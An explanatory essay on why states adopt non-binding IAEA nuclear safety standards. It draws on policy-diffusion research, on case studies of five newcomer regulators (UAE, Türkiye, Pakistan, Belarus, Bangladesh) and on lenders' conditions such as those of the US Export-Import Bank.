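# Why states voluntarily adopt non-binding international safety standards

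## What voluntary adoption means and how it is explained

An international safety standard sets out how to keep a hazardous activity from doing harm. Some standards are part of treaties and bind the states that join, but many are non-binding, meaning they are rules or recommendations from an international body that states have no legal duty to follow. States still write non-binding standards into their own rules in fields such as nuclear power, food, banking and the control of money laundering. Their reasons for doing so also matter for artificial intelligence, because an international agency might one day issue AI safety standards without the power to enforce them.

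Nuclear safety is the clearest case of voluntary adoption. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Statute also authorises it to "establish or adopt" safety standards, and it has published more than 200. Madsen writes in *Know the IAEA Safety Standards*, an explainer on the agency's website, that the standards do not legally bind countries and that member states apply them "at their own discretion". He adds that a country choosing to apply them often looks to adopt them in its national regulations.

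The standards come in three layers. The Safety Fundamentals state the objective and principles in language a non-expert can follow, for example that whoever runs a facility has primary responsibility for its safety. The Safety Requirements set out what an operator or government must do to meet those principles, using "shall". The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the Requirements, using "should", and a user may take an equivalent measure instead. No operator has to obey a "shall" in the Requirements until a national legislature or regulator adopts it.

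Committees of experts from member states review the drafts and settle them by consensus. The agency's Board of Governors, a rotating group of states, approves the Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General issues the Guides. According to Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, the agency at first picked committee members purely for technical competence and later invited every member state to nominate someone, to win broader adherence. Tonhauser, who then headed the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, adds that lawyers take no part in the process.

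The IAEA's safety standards are binding in two cases. They bind the agency in its own operations and in projects it assists, and some become binding through other international rules. For example, the agency's rules for transporting radioactive material are used in the United Nations recommendations on dangerous goods, the requirements of the international aviation and maritime organisations, and the European agreements on road and rail freight. A state that follows the transport rules may therefore be meeting an obligation it accepted elsewhere, so transport is weak evidence about why states follow standards voluntarily.

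### Four things that people call adoption

Governments, agencies and scholars use the word "adoption" for at least four different acts, and a state can perform one without the others.

Political endorsement is the easiest form of adoption. When the IAEA revised its codes for nuclear power plants, its Director General wrote to governments asking whether they considered the codes appropriate as guidance for national requirements. A government could say yes without changing anything. Tonhauser uses endorsements to argue that non-binding instruments sometimes do better than treaties. By early 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to the agency's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, adopted in 2003. Over the same years, only 10 states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety and only 47 joined the main convention on protecting nuclear material from theft.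 This comparison overstates the Code's relative success, because a political commitment requires much less of a government than ratification does. Both treaties had also been open since well before 2003, so the keenest states had presumably joined already.

A state can go further by copying a standard into its own law. The United States endorsed the same Code, and Congress then wrote its central ideas into the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned them into orders, and later regulations, for the firms and hospitals that hold radioactive sources.

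A regulator can also keep its own rules and use the international standards as a benchmark. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) did this when it reviewed the principles its inspectors use to judge nuclear sites, as ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains. A search of British rules for wording copied from the IAEA standards could therefore miss their influence entirely.

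Safety depends on whether states apply a standard in practice, and their written rules are a poor guide to that. Walter's *Governing finance* found varying degrees of "mock" compliance with financial standards in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s.

Here, adoption means incorporating all or part of a standard into national law, regulation, licences or guidance. Endorsing a standard does not count on its own, but benchmarking against it does if the regulator changes its own guidance as a result. A standard can be adopted without being applied. When national rules match the standard but nobody applies or enforces them, this is called paper compliance.

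### Five explanations

Four explanations assume that a state adopts a standard to get something it wants. The fifth, a rival to the other four, is that stronger states or markets leave the state little choice.

A state may adopt international standards to borrow expertise it lacks. Writing rules for a reactor takes engineers, physicists and lawyers who know the technology, and a newcomer country, one building its first nuclear power plant, has few of them. The United Arab Emirates was in that position when it wrote its nuclear law in 2009. A newcomer's regulator wants workable rules before construction starts, and an IAEA standard gives it the agreed judgement of people from countries with decades of operating experience. Many countries seek this kind of help. Tonhauser reports that more than 100 member states had received IAEA help drafting national legislation, although the programme covered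 treaties as well as standards.

A decision has legitimacy when citizens, neighbours or courts accept it because it follows a rule they respect. A government that wants to build near a border faces people who have no particular reason to trust its engineers. If it bases its decision on a rule that the neighbours' own experts helped draft, the dispute narrows to whether it followed that rule.

A non-binding standard may also serve as a legal defence. International law requires states to exercise due diligence, meaning a certain care in preventing harm from their territory to others, and such a standard can help a court judge whether a state has done so. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, held that the standards relevant to due diligence "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", including,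 "as appropriate", recommended technical norms and practices.

The opinion concerns climate change, advisory opinions do not themselves bind states, and the Court did not hold that following a technical norm is always enough. But the Court was applying the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and lawyers can apply its reasoning to other hazards. The Court also expects more care from states with developed economies and strong institutions, though poorer states must still do what they can. If that is right, rich states have the most to lose by ignoring a standard, whereas the borrowed-expertise explanation would suggest that poorer states do.

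Vendors and lenders give states a reason to adopt international standards. A state that wants a reactor often buys it from a vendor country, whose companies supply the technology and whose regulator first approved it, and often borrows to pay for it. The vendor wants to avoid an accident abroad involving its design, and the lender wants to avoid financing a plant that never gets an operating licence. Both need an assurance they can check without mastering an unfamiliar legal system. An international standard provides this, so the buyer adopts it to get the reactor or the loan. Similarly, on a small scale, a state that accepts IAEA assistance accepts the agency's standards for that project.

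In a peer review, experts from other states examine a country's regulator or rules against an agreed standard. The IAEA organises such missions, which end in recommendations that the host is free to ignore. The host regulator wants a good reputation among colleagues it will meet again. It may also want evidence it can use at home, such as a finding that it has too few inspectors, which would help in a budget negotiation. A regulator that knows the visitors will work through the standard has a reason to bring its rules into line before they arrive.

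The rival explanation is coercion, which Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, describe as powerful countries manipulating the opportunities and constraints of weaker ones, directly or through organisations they influence. Hard coercion uses force, or economic costs and benefits; *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) mentions threatened sanctions and promised aid. Soft coercion involves no threat. Dominant countries may settle on one approach, such as the Basel Accord on bank capital, which everyone else is then expected to join. They may also change the situation so much that others have to follow, as Mexico did after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. An even softer form is to supply the theories and information that other governments use to think about the problem.

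*The International Politics of Harmonization*, a study of capital market rules, considers whether other jurisdictions have their own incentive to copy the dominant financial centres, and whether those centres suffer when others do not copy. If other jurisdictions have that incentive, market forces can presumably spread the rules without pressure from a strong state. One would expect a strong state to press others to adopt its rules when they lack that incentive and their failure to copy harms its financial centre.

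A lender's demand differs slightly from outright pressure. A government can avoid the lender's condition by forgoing the loan, but it is harder to avoid a market where participants distrust every state that has not adopted the standard.

### The research on how policies spread

Political scientists study these processes as policy diffusion, in which the policies of one country, state or city influence those of another. *The politics of policy diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2019) lists the four mechanisms used in the field: learning, competition, coercion and emulation (imitation).

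Learning is a change of belief in response to evidence from elsewhere. In the version economists favour, a government assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about what works, then updates them using Bayes' rule. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the observed evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Consistent evidence moves the government towards one hypothesis and reduces its uncertainty, though Simmons and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee that it reaches the truth.

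Relying on borrowed expertise resembles learning only in part. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that ten years without one are likely under an excellent standard and nearly as likely under a mediocre one, so a clean record is weak evidence of a standard's quality. A newcomer country that copies an IAEA standard has mostly learned whom to trust. Simmons and colleagues note that this kind of short-cut learning, in which officials take their cues from countries they already know, tends towards imitation.

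In imitation proper, a policy spreads because governments have come to see it as appropriate, regardless of whether it works. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, describe this as a shift in the burden of proof, in which advocates must at first argue for a new policy, but opponents must argue against it once it is widely accepted. Seeking legitimacy also counts as imitation, although the wish for a legal defence is more calculating than the word implies. Peer review falls between learning and imitation, because a visiting team brings both information and a view of what a proper regulator looks like.

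Under competition, governments follow their rivals to attract or keep resources such as investment and export orders. Lenders' demands work through competition when a government adopts a standard because the country next door has done so and now borrows more cheaply. They work through coercion when a lender dictates terms to a state that cannot borrow elsewhere. The rival explanation is mostly coercion, but it is competition where the pressure comes from markets.

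Applying diffusion theory to international standards requires some caution. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude coercion from diffusion because, in their view, diffusion has no central actor coordinating the spread, but an international standard does have a central author. Simmons and colleagues, by contrast, allow international organisations to mediate diffusion. The difference matters because two states may end up with identical rules without either having looked at the other, which Maggetti and Gilardi compare to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain.

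### What each explanation leads one to expect

The table lists what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main one. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, not findings. The last column is the most speculative because the diffusion research cited here covers how states adopt policies, not what happens to those policies once the original reason for adopting them is gone.

| Explanation | Who adopts first | Which parts | Does practice follow text? | When the pressure ends (inference) |
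|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed expertise | Newcomer countries and small regulators | Whole documents, including technical detail | As far as staff and money allow | Rules stay; the regulator rewrites them as it gains experience |
| Legitimacy and legal defence | States with a disputed project or worried neighbours | The parts a critic or a court would examine | Yes on the disputed matter, less surely elsewhere | Rules stay while the dispute could return |
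| Vendors and lenders | States seeking a reactor or a loan | Whatever the contract names | Yes for the financed project, while payments or supplies continue | Upkeep slackens; later editions of the standard go unread |
| Peer review | States that expect a mission | What reviewers look at, chiefly the regulator's powers and organisation | Fairly well, if reviewers visit sites and return | Slow drift away from the standard |
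| Pressure from stronger states or markets | States most dependent on whoever is pressing | The parts outsiders can see and score | Often not, where compliance is costly at home | Rules lapse or become a dead letter, unless local interests now rely on them |

Some entries have support from other fields. Simmons and colleagues hold that anyone alleging coercion must name the coercer, show that the coercer favours the policy, identify how it exerts influence, and find more adoption among the states that depend on it. Walter's four East Asian cases fit the expectation about practice under pressure, because real compliance would have been very costly for private firms there and politically hard for governments. His earlier working paper, *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004), reports that compliance varied considerably across both countries and standards, which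 is evidence against any account in which pressure alone determines the result.

A gap between text and practice does not prove coercion, however. Simmons and colleagues cite work by Strang and Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. The poorer states lacked the resources to carry out the norm they had signed up to. States can therefore adopt a rule without carrying it out because of imitation or borrowed expertise as well as pressure, so it matters why the rule is not enforced. An inspectorate without staff suggests that the government lacks the means, while a staffed one with orders to leave certain companies alone suggests that the government never wanted the rule.

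### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

The motives for adoption are hard to separate because they act together. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that in poorer countries, banks and regulators want a better reputation with foreign investors and regulators, ideas come in from international policy circles, and politicians want capital, all of which encourage the adoption of international banking standards. Statistical studies have the same problem. In a study of investment treaties summarised by Simmons and colleagues, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries signed more readily when their closest competitors had signed. Countries drawing on International Monetary Fund (IMF) money also signed more readily, which could reflect pressure, as did countries in years when the treaties seemed to be bringing in investment, which looks like learning.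 Elkins, Guzman and Simmons thought competition was the strongest influence but could not rule out the others.

Inconsistent measurement makes the mechanisms of diffusion harder to tell apart. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on diffusion published between 1990 and 2012 and found that scholars used the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same one. For example, scholars often use the number of earlier adopters to measure imitation, but that number does not identify any norm. Membership of the same organisation could indicate that officials exchange information or that they absorb shared norms. This ambiguity makes it difficult to study the IAEA, where the committee that passes on technical knowledge is also where a regulator earns its reputation.

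Officials' explanations are a limited guide to why a state adopted a standard. A minister presenting a nuclear bill will cite international best practice, a respectable reason that may well be true, and will probably not mention that a bank asked for a particular clause. Officials can also overstate outside pressure by complaining publicly about conditions they privately wanted. Simmons and colleagues mention Vreeland's argument that governments often accept IMF loans because they want someone outside to impose the conditions.

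The more useful evidence comes from states where one of the supposed reasons for adoption is missing. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, has plenty of its own experts and little need to rely on outside expertise, but it still checked its principles against the IAEA's.

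## Five nuclear regulators and the sources of their rules

If states adopt safety standards to borrow expertise, the evidence should be strongest in countries new to nuclear power. In the IAEA's *Experiences of Member States in Building a Regulatory Framework* (2021), regulators from Bangladesh, Belarus, Pakistan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) describe how they built up their rules and staff. Four of the five countries are newcomers, while Pakistan had run a nuclear power plant since 1971 and was adding more.

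The regulators wrote these accounts themselves, under common headings, and the IAEA neither checked them against its standards nor vouched for their accuracy. A regulator writing for the agency that issues the standards has an obvious reason to stress how closely it follows them. The sample is also skewed, because all five countries had already committed to a plant and were willing to describe their experience. The accounts are therefore better evidence of how regulators use the standards than of how many states ignore them. They are somewhat more credible because the regulators admit to problems, including serious staff shortages.

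All five countries bought their reactors from China, Russia or South Korea. In each case a similar plant, known as a reference plant, already had a licence in the vendor country.

### The United Arab Emirates

Before its nuclear programme, the UAE had only a radiation regulator, which oversaw hospitals, universities and firms that used radioactive sources and had issued three regulations. A forecast that electricity demand would grow by about 9% a year prompted the government to publish a nuclear policy in April 2008. The policy committed the country to conforming to IAEA standards, 17 months before it had a nuclear regulator and 20 months before it chose a supplier.

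The nuclear law of September 2009 created that regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). Article 38 requires FANR, when it writes regulations and guides, to consider comments from stakeholders, information from experts and "internationally recognized standards and recommendations, such as IAEA Safety Standards". Because FANR only has to consider these standards, it could depart from one without breaking the law, but its internal procedure is stricter. Drafting starts with the relevant IAEA texts, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), the report of a peer review that December.

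FANR wrote its regulations in general terms, to suit any modern reactor, and issued them in the order the project needed them. It had seven ready before the application to build the first two reactors arrived in December 2010. They covered management systems, siting, design, radiation doses, the calculation of accident probabilities, the contents of a construction application, and physical protection. Rules on matters such as operation, operator training and decommissioning could come later.

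For its guides, which tell an operator how it can satisfy a regulation, FANR adopted documents from the vendor country as far as it could. The reactor it was licensing, South Korea's APR-1400, was developed from American technology, so the guides refer to both Korean standards and those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA reviewers thought that the choice of this design, together with the similarity of Korean and American rules, had "greatly facilitated" FANR's work. By December 2011, little more than two years after its creation, FANR had 13 regulations and five guides, with another seven regulations and 11 guides in preparation.

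The UAE also bought expertise directly. The body planning the nuclear programme recruited FANR's future director general and other senior staff before the nuclear law existed. By the time the construction application arrived, FANR employed about 110 people, including experienced foreigners. It made extensive use of technical support organisations (firms or institutes that do specialist work for regulators) to draft its nuclear power rules. Three such organisations from the United States and Europe then reviewed parts of the application, such as siting, reactor design and safety analysis. FANR's Korean counterpart shared its own safety assessment of the reference plant, and FANR was the only one of the five regulators to report using such an assessment in its review. FANR made the final decision itself and gave contractors less work on later applications as its own staff grew.

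The 2011 review team had 13 regulatory experts from 12 countries, supported by IAEA staff. It listed FANR's extensive use of IAEA standards as a good practice. Its leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, said in the IAEA press release that the speed of the UAE's progress had impressed the team. But praise for using IAEA standards was to be expected, because the IAEA organised the review and the team assessed FANR against those standards.

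The IAEA review team found that FANR had no clear procedure for supervising and evaluating the consultants who helped its inspectors, and no set interval for checking whether its regulations were still fit for purpose. FANR also accepted laboratories approved by British or American bodies to measure workers' radiation doses, without approving any itself. The team found that this did not fully meet IAEA requirements. It pointed out that a nuclear plant needs laboratories that can quickly report a contaminated worker's dose, and that foreign approval does not guarantee that one will be available.

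Enforcement lagged behind the rules. FANR's inspectors had no power to act on the spot. FANR issued only "safety recommendations" to hospitals and firms that mishandled radioactive sources until 1 December 2011, when it began full enforcement, four days before the reviewers arrived. It planned to finish its rules on administrative fines by the end of 2012, but a follow-up team was still asking for them in January 2015, and the cabinet issued them later that year. The 2011 team also wanted a national policy on radioactive waste "in the shortest timeframe". The government was still consulting on one when FANR wrote its account for the IAEA case studies.

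FANR could assemble technical requirements from foreign texts in about two years, but the fines and the waste policy needed decisions from the rest of the government. The delays did not stop the programme, and all four reactors were in commercial operation by September 2024.

### Türkiye

Türkiye came to nuclear power with far more experience. Its first research reactor started up in 1962, and it had about 20 regulations on the safety and security of nuclear facilities before its current programme began. The regulator at the time, the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority (TAEK), did not know which reactor the country would buy, since several earlier attempts to buy one had failed, so it kept most of its rules technology-neutral and based them on IAEA requirements. The regulations on safety principles and design date from 2008 and the one on siting from 2009, before Türkiye signed its agreement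 with Russia for four reactors at Akkuyu in May 2010.

These rules left gaps for licensing a particular design. The government was also planning a second plant with a Japanese consortium, so TAEK might have to apply two vendors' rules at once, on a schedule it called "aggressive". TAEK responded with a directive, which the Turkish case study dates to 2012 and the IAEA overview to 2011. Under the directive, the applicant lists the rules that will govern its project. The list combines Turkish legislation, IAEA requirements, the vendor country's requirements and, where necessary, rules from a third country. The applicant negotiates the list with TAEK, whose decision-making commission approves it. TAEK says it took the approach from advice by the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA.

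The commission approved the Akkuyu list in November 2012, a few months after it approved Novovoronezh II in Russia as the reference plant. The list consists mainly of Turkish regulations, the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements, and Russian regulations.

In this unusual form of adoption, an IAEA text becomes a condition of one project without the regulator having to rewrite it as a Turkish regulation. The method also lets the applicant help choose the rules it must obey, and the applicant at Akkuyu was a Turkish company wholly owned by a Russian consortium. TAEK could refuse the list of rules, but would have needed to know the Russian rulebook well to notice an omission.

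TAEK asked for translations of every foreign document on the list but found it difficult to ensure their quality. It also warns that the foreign requirements belong to a different legal system and "may create unexpected weaknesses" in a new one. This could happen if, for instance, a Russian rule relied on an inspection by another Russian authority that had no equivalent in Türkiye.

This is a warning against using another country's regulations as a template. It seems to apply beyond Türkiye, because experts from 20 countries who compared their experience in Vienna in 2019 reported that their main challenges included understanding and translating the vendor country's rules.

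Existing Turkish law also caused problems. Public procurement rules delayed the hiring of outside reviewers, and ordinary laws on fire safety and building inspection contradicted nuclear safety principles in places. The government dealt with such conflicts by exempting nuclear facilities and putting them under the nuclear regulator, which added to its work.

Türkiye was slower to follow the IAEA in making its regulator independent. IAEA standards call for a regulator separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy, but TAEK had promotional duties and ran some nuclear facilities itself. The government created a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Authority, in July 2018, three months after TAEK had licensed the construction of the first Akkuyu reactor. Türkiye therefore had IAEA-based design rules a decade before it had the kind of regulator the IAEA recommends. TAEK could issue technical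 regulations on its own authority, but it could not enact the new nuclear law it had drafted.

### Pakistan, Belarus and Bangladesh

Pakistan's early regulations followed the requirements of vendor countries, and later ones largely adopted or adapted IAEA standards. Where Pakistan has no regulation of its own, its regulator may apply the latest American regulations or IAEA standards.

The order of events does not fit the borrowed-expertise explanation well. The Pakistani regulator had about 850 employees in 2017, its own training institute and two in-house centres for safety analysis, so its need to borrow expertise was presumably falling as it moved towards IAEA standards. The regulator gives no reason for the change. Pakistan's first power reactor came from Canada and the later ones from China, so a common set of requirements may have been more convenient than two vendors' rulebooks. The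 regulator may also have come to care more about its standing among foreign colleagues as it gained experience.

Belarus bought two reactors from Russia. The government created its regulator, Gosatomnadzor, in 2007 as a department of the Ministry for Emergency Situations. Belarus has published 28 technical rules for the plant, and most of those on siting and construction were ready before licensing began. Where it has no rule of its own, a presidential decree allows the use of Russian technical regulations if they follow international standards. On paper, this condition excludes Russian rules that fall short of those standards, but Gosatomnadzor gives no example of a rule being excluded, and a small regulator would struggle to check them all.

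Bangladesh also bought two Russian reactors, for Rooppur, and had the fewest rules of its own. Its regulator, the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA), began work in 2013. By the time of the IAEA case studies, it had issued two documents, one on evaluating sites for nuclear plants and one on its staff's terms of service. For everything else it relied on rules from 1997, which list the standards that licence holders must follow. Where the list does not cover a subject, the regulator generally follows IAEA standards. If it finds those inadequate, it may adopt another country's standards, and BAERA used this provision to recognise the Russian rules.

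On paper, Bangladesh gives IAEA standards a more direct role than the other four do because it has written so little itself. In practice, it relied on Russia. BAERA has a contract with VO Safety, the technical support organisation of the Russian regulator. The contract covers reviewing licensing documents, carrying out inspections, drafting regulations and training staff. VO Safety has the advantage of knowing the design, but the Russian regulator had already licensed a similar plant in Russia, and its own support organisation has little reason to question that decision.

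The accounts of Bangladesh and Pakistan also show that a legal obligation can do little by itself. The binding Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion. It entered into force for Bangladesh in 1996, but parliament passed the law creating an independent regulator only in 2012, once the Rooppur project was under way. Pakistan set up a partly independent board in 1994, the year it signed the convention, and a fully independent authority in 2001.

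The newcomers' projects have since fared differently. Both Belarusian reactors are in commercial operation, whereas Akkuyu and Rooppur missed their planned start in 2023.

### General rules from the IAEA, technical detail from the vendor country

The table compares the five regulators. The staff figures count different things, so they give only a rough idea of each regulator's capacity.

| Country | Source of general rules | Source of technical detail | Staff of the regulator | Outside help with the safety review |
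|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | IAEA standards | South Korean and US documents | About 110 in 2010, when the construction application arrived | US and European organisations; the Korean regulator |
| Türkiye | Turkish regulations based on IAEA requirements, plus IAEA texts | Russian rules | About 73 technical staff in 2016 | Czech and German firms |
| Pakistan | Vendor rules at first, later IAEA standards | US rules or IAEA standards where it has none | About 850 in 2017 | Chinese institutes; a Slovak firm |
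| Belarus | Its own laws and rules | Its own technical rules, with Russian ones in the gaps | 39 at first, 82 posts from 2013 | A Belarusian research institute; European experts |
| Bangladesh | The 1997 rules, with IAEA standards as the default | Russian rules | 30 technical staff in 2019 | The Russian regulator's support organisation; local and other foreign experts |

Most of the five regulators set general requirements in their national rules, often taking them from the IAEA, and relied on the vendor country's documents for technical detail.

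IAEA requirements tend to describe a result and leave the method open, because experts from many states have to agree on them and they have to suit many designs and legal systems. A vendor country's rules developed around its own plants and can be much more specific. For example, the Korean technical code that applies to the UAE's reactors obliges the operator or the manufacturer to hire an authorised agency to inspect components that matter for safety. The vendor's engineers have already designed the plant to meet their own country's rules, so a buyer that insisted on different ones might have to pay for new analysis or a redesign, and would lose much of the benefit of buying a plant that another regulator had already examined.

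The borrowed-expertise explanation only half fits these cases. It predicts that newcomers will take whole documents from the IAEA, including the technical detail. The newcomers did take the detail from abroad, but mostly from the vendor country. South Korea, the United States and Russia probably supplied most of the technical criteria in the newcomers' rules, with the IAEA some way behind. The agency has more influence on which subjects the rules cover and what powers the regulator holds. All five regulators can issue or propose regulations, license activities, inspect them and punish violations, which are among the core functions the IAEA recommends.

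A state acquires some foreign rules simply by buying a reactor. This resembles the softest form of coercion, since the vendor country supplies information and threatens nobody. But the buyer can choose its vendor, and IAEA standards can help keep that choice open. Türkiye and the UAE both wrote, or promised to write, rules based on IAEA standards before choosing a supplier. If either had started from one vendor's rules, the other bidders would have been at a disadvantage.

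### Whether copied rules help a regulator that is short of staff

To license a reactor, a regulator has to examine a safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes the site and the design and argues that the plant will withstand various failures. A good rule specifies what the report must demonstrate, but the regulator still needs people who can judge whether the demonstration is correct, and others who can inspect the site to check that the builders are following the design.

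The UAE had its rules and staff in place by the time the application arrived, but Bangladesh had too few of both. Its regulator, BAERA, licensed the construction of the country's two reactors in 2017 and 2018, and had 30 technical staff in 2019. BAERA estimated that it needed 360 officers and staff in total by the end of 2025, which the IAEA notes was three years after the planned date for loading fuel.

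Belarus and Türkiye were in between. In 2013, the year Belarus licensed the first foundations, Gosatomnadzor's posts rose from 39 to 82, but only after an international review team had recommended more resources. It had to recruit 45 people quickly, 22 of them young professionals with no regulatory experience. In Türkiye, TAEK calculated that it needed 120 technical staff by 2016 and had about 73 that June. It also warned that experienced people tend to leave because the nuclear industry and international organisations want them too.

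Management systems also show the difference between having a standard and applying it. IAEA standards require a regulator to document how it does its work, including licensing and inspection, and all five regulators say they are committed to doing so. FANR had its system in place early. The head of Gosatomnadzor ordered work on one in 2015, after Belarus had issued its site and construction licences, and BAERA was still drafting its manual after issuing the equivalent licences in Bangladesh. These delays seem to reflect a lack of means more than a lack of will, since nothing in the accounts suggests that either government wanted its regulator to be disorganised.

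This doesn't mean that these regulators should have written their own rules. The same few people would have had to do it, leaving less time for the application, and they would probably have produced something worse than the IAEA's version. Familiar rules also make it easier to hire help. TAEK employed a Czech firm to help review the first Akkuyu reactor and a German one for the second. Foreign reviewers can presumably work faster when the requirements include IAEA texts they already know.

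A regulator that hires contractors must still be able to tell when they are wrong. Under IAEA guidance on inspections, a regulator that uses consultants should have staff who can supervise them and evaluate their work independently. FANR, the best resourced of the four newcomers, had not worked out how to do this when the 2011 team visited. A small regulator that copies a rule therefore avoids most of the work of drafting it but still has to do nearly all the work of applying it.

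The UAE probably adopted IAEA standards at least as much to be trusted abroad as to make up for a lack of experts at home. Its government could afford to hire people to write rules from scratch, but the people it hired started from IAEA texts. It committed to IAEA standards in a policy paper that gave equal prominence to transparency and to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which mattered to foreign governments as much as to engineers. FANR's account presents the UAE's experience as a model for states that want "to gain international support" for nuclear power. Türkiye is a clearer example of borrowed expertise, because TAEK had to write rules for a reactor nobody had yet chosen, and IAEA requirements solved a large part of that problem.

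### What reactor vendors ask for

None of the five regulators reports that reactor vendors pressed it to use IAEA standards. This is only weak evidence that vendors' demands were not the main reason for adoption, since an official writing for an IAEA publication would rather describe the agency's standards as a free choice. The dates are better evidence. The UAE promised to follow IAEA standards 20 months before it picked its Korean supplier, and Türkiye issued its IAEA-based rules on plant design two years before it signed with Russia. Either government might have been anticipating what a vendor would want, but neither was responding to the terms of a signed contract.

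The vendors also didn't require a strong regulator before they would build. A Russian contractor started work on Belarus's first reactor in 2013, while Gosatomnadzor was still looking for staff, and construction at Rooppur went ahead while BAERA was far smaller than it thought necessary.

Reactor exporters have publicly stated what they expect of customers. The Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct appeared in September 2011, after several years of talks convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Adopters included Areva of France, Westinghouse of the United States and Korea Electric Power Corporation, which led the consortium that built the UAE's plant. The Principles cover safety, security, the environment and spent fuel, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation, and business ethics. Under the safety principle,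 a vendor should reasonably conclude, before signing a contract, that the customer's country has, or will have in time, the laws and the regulator that nuclear power requires.

That would give a state a commercial reason to adopt IAEA standards, because the vendor could conveniently use them to reach its judgement. But the Principles are also voluntary, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring them. A vendor that turned down a badly prepared customer would also risk losing the sale to a less careful competitor, and the temptation to sell anyway is greatest when the vendor's own government is backing the deal.

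There is little sign that the Principles changed what these five countries did. None of the regulators mentions them. They also came too late to influence the UAE's choice of supplier in 2009, Türkiye's agreement in 2010 or the one Belarus signed in March 2011. They may have helped prevent some sales elsewhere, but case studies of countries that bought reactors cannot show this.

The vendor countries' influence on these regulators is easier to see in the rules and help that came with the plants. The UAE incorporated Korean documents into its guides, Türkiye added Russian regulations to its list, and the Russian regulator's support organisation was helping Bangladesh write its own regulations.

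## What lenders and aid agencies require of nuclear projects

Reactor vendors seem to have asked little of their customers' regulators, but lenders have more leverage. A nuclear plant costs billions before it sells any electricity, and a lender can withhold the money until the borrower's country meets its terms. Some lenders include IAEA safety standards in those terms, so a state that refuses the standards may lose the loan.

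### The US Export-Import Bank

The Export-Import Bank of the United States, or EXIM, is a government agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods. For a new reactor, it offers loans and guarantees that run for up to 22 years after construction and cover up to 85% of the American export contract. EXIM requires the project to comply with IAEA standards and guides on the regulatory regime, siting, design, construction, commissioning and operation. The host government must also have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and EXIM expects it to have joined an international convention on compensation for nuclear damage.

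EXIM's *Environmental and Social Guidelines* cover the host country's regulatory regime as well as the plant. They require the country to have a legal code on nuclear regulation and an established regulator capable of sound licensing. The regulator should be independent and should demonstrate that it is qualified to oversee the project from siting to decommissioning, in accordance with the IAEA's requirements on legal and regulatory frameworks. Its licensing process should follow IAEA guides on subjects such as staffing, inspection and enforcement. The IAEA issues those guides only as recommendations, so EXIM expects more of a borrower's regulator than the IAEA expects of its own members.

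The borrower has to meet the edition of each standard in force when EXIM approves the financing. A country that copied an IAEA text years earlier may therefore have to update its rules to get the loan. This requirement gives the country no reason to keep up with editions published after approval.

EXIM has had separate nuclear guidelines since October 1995. The July 2004 version already used the IAEA's guidelines as the main benchmark, with World Bank guidelines as a supplement. EXIM's *Nuclear Guidelines* for reactors from countries such as Canada, France and South Korea, which cite a 2003 IAEA standard, called for an independent and qualified regulator whose licensing followed IAEA requirements. The current guidelines, from 2013, are longer and more specific. For example, they call for the regulator to demonstrate its qualifications and for the project to address any changes recommended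 after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

The 2004 guidelines stated that if a project fell short, EXIM's board could refuse the loan, attach conditions to reduce the harm, or lend anyway. EXIM also disclaimed responsibility for the plant's ultimate safety, leaving that to the state operating the plant. It had reason to be flexible because its charter requires it to keep its financing competitive with what other exporting countries offer. EXIM's current list of terms uses the stricter-sounding phrase "subject to compliance", but the international rules for export lenders still allow exceptions.

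For small modular reactors, which manufacturers build largely in factories, EXIM also requires approval of the design from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a foreign regulator it accepts as equivalent. EXIM evidently doesn't think a promise to follow IAEA standards is enough to show that a new design is safe. Like the newcomers' regulators, it combines the IAEA's general requirements with the judgement of a regulator that has examined the particular reactor.

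It is hard to establish how often these terms have changed a borrower's rules. *U.S. approach to financing role* (Farrell, 2016) lists 12 places where EXIM had financed nuclear projects, including Brazil, Japan, Romania, South Korea and Spain. Several of these places already had working reactors and nuclear regulators before EXIM had any nuclear guidelines.

### The common rules for export lenders

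A lender with strict terms may lose business to a laxer one, and its country's manufacturers then lose the export order. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, have tried to prevent this with shared rules. One set limits the financial terms of export credits, so that exporters "compete on price/quality, not finance terms", as Farrell puts it. Another, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2012), revised in 2016, covers environmental and social standards.

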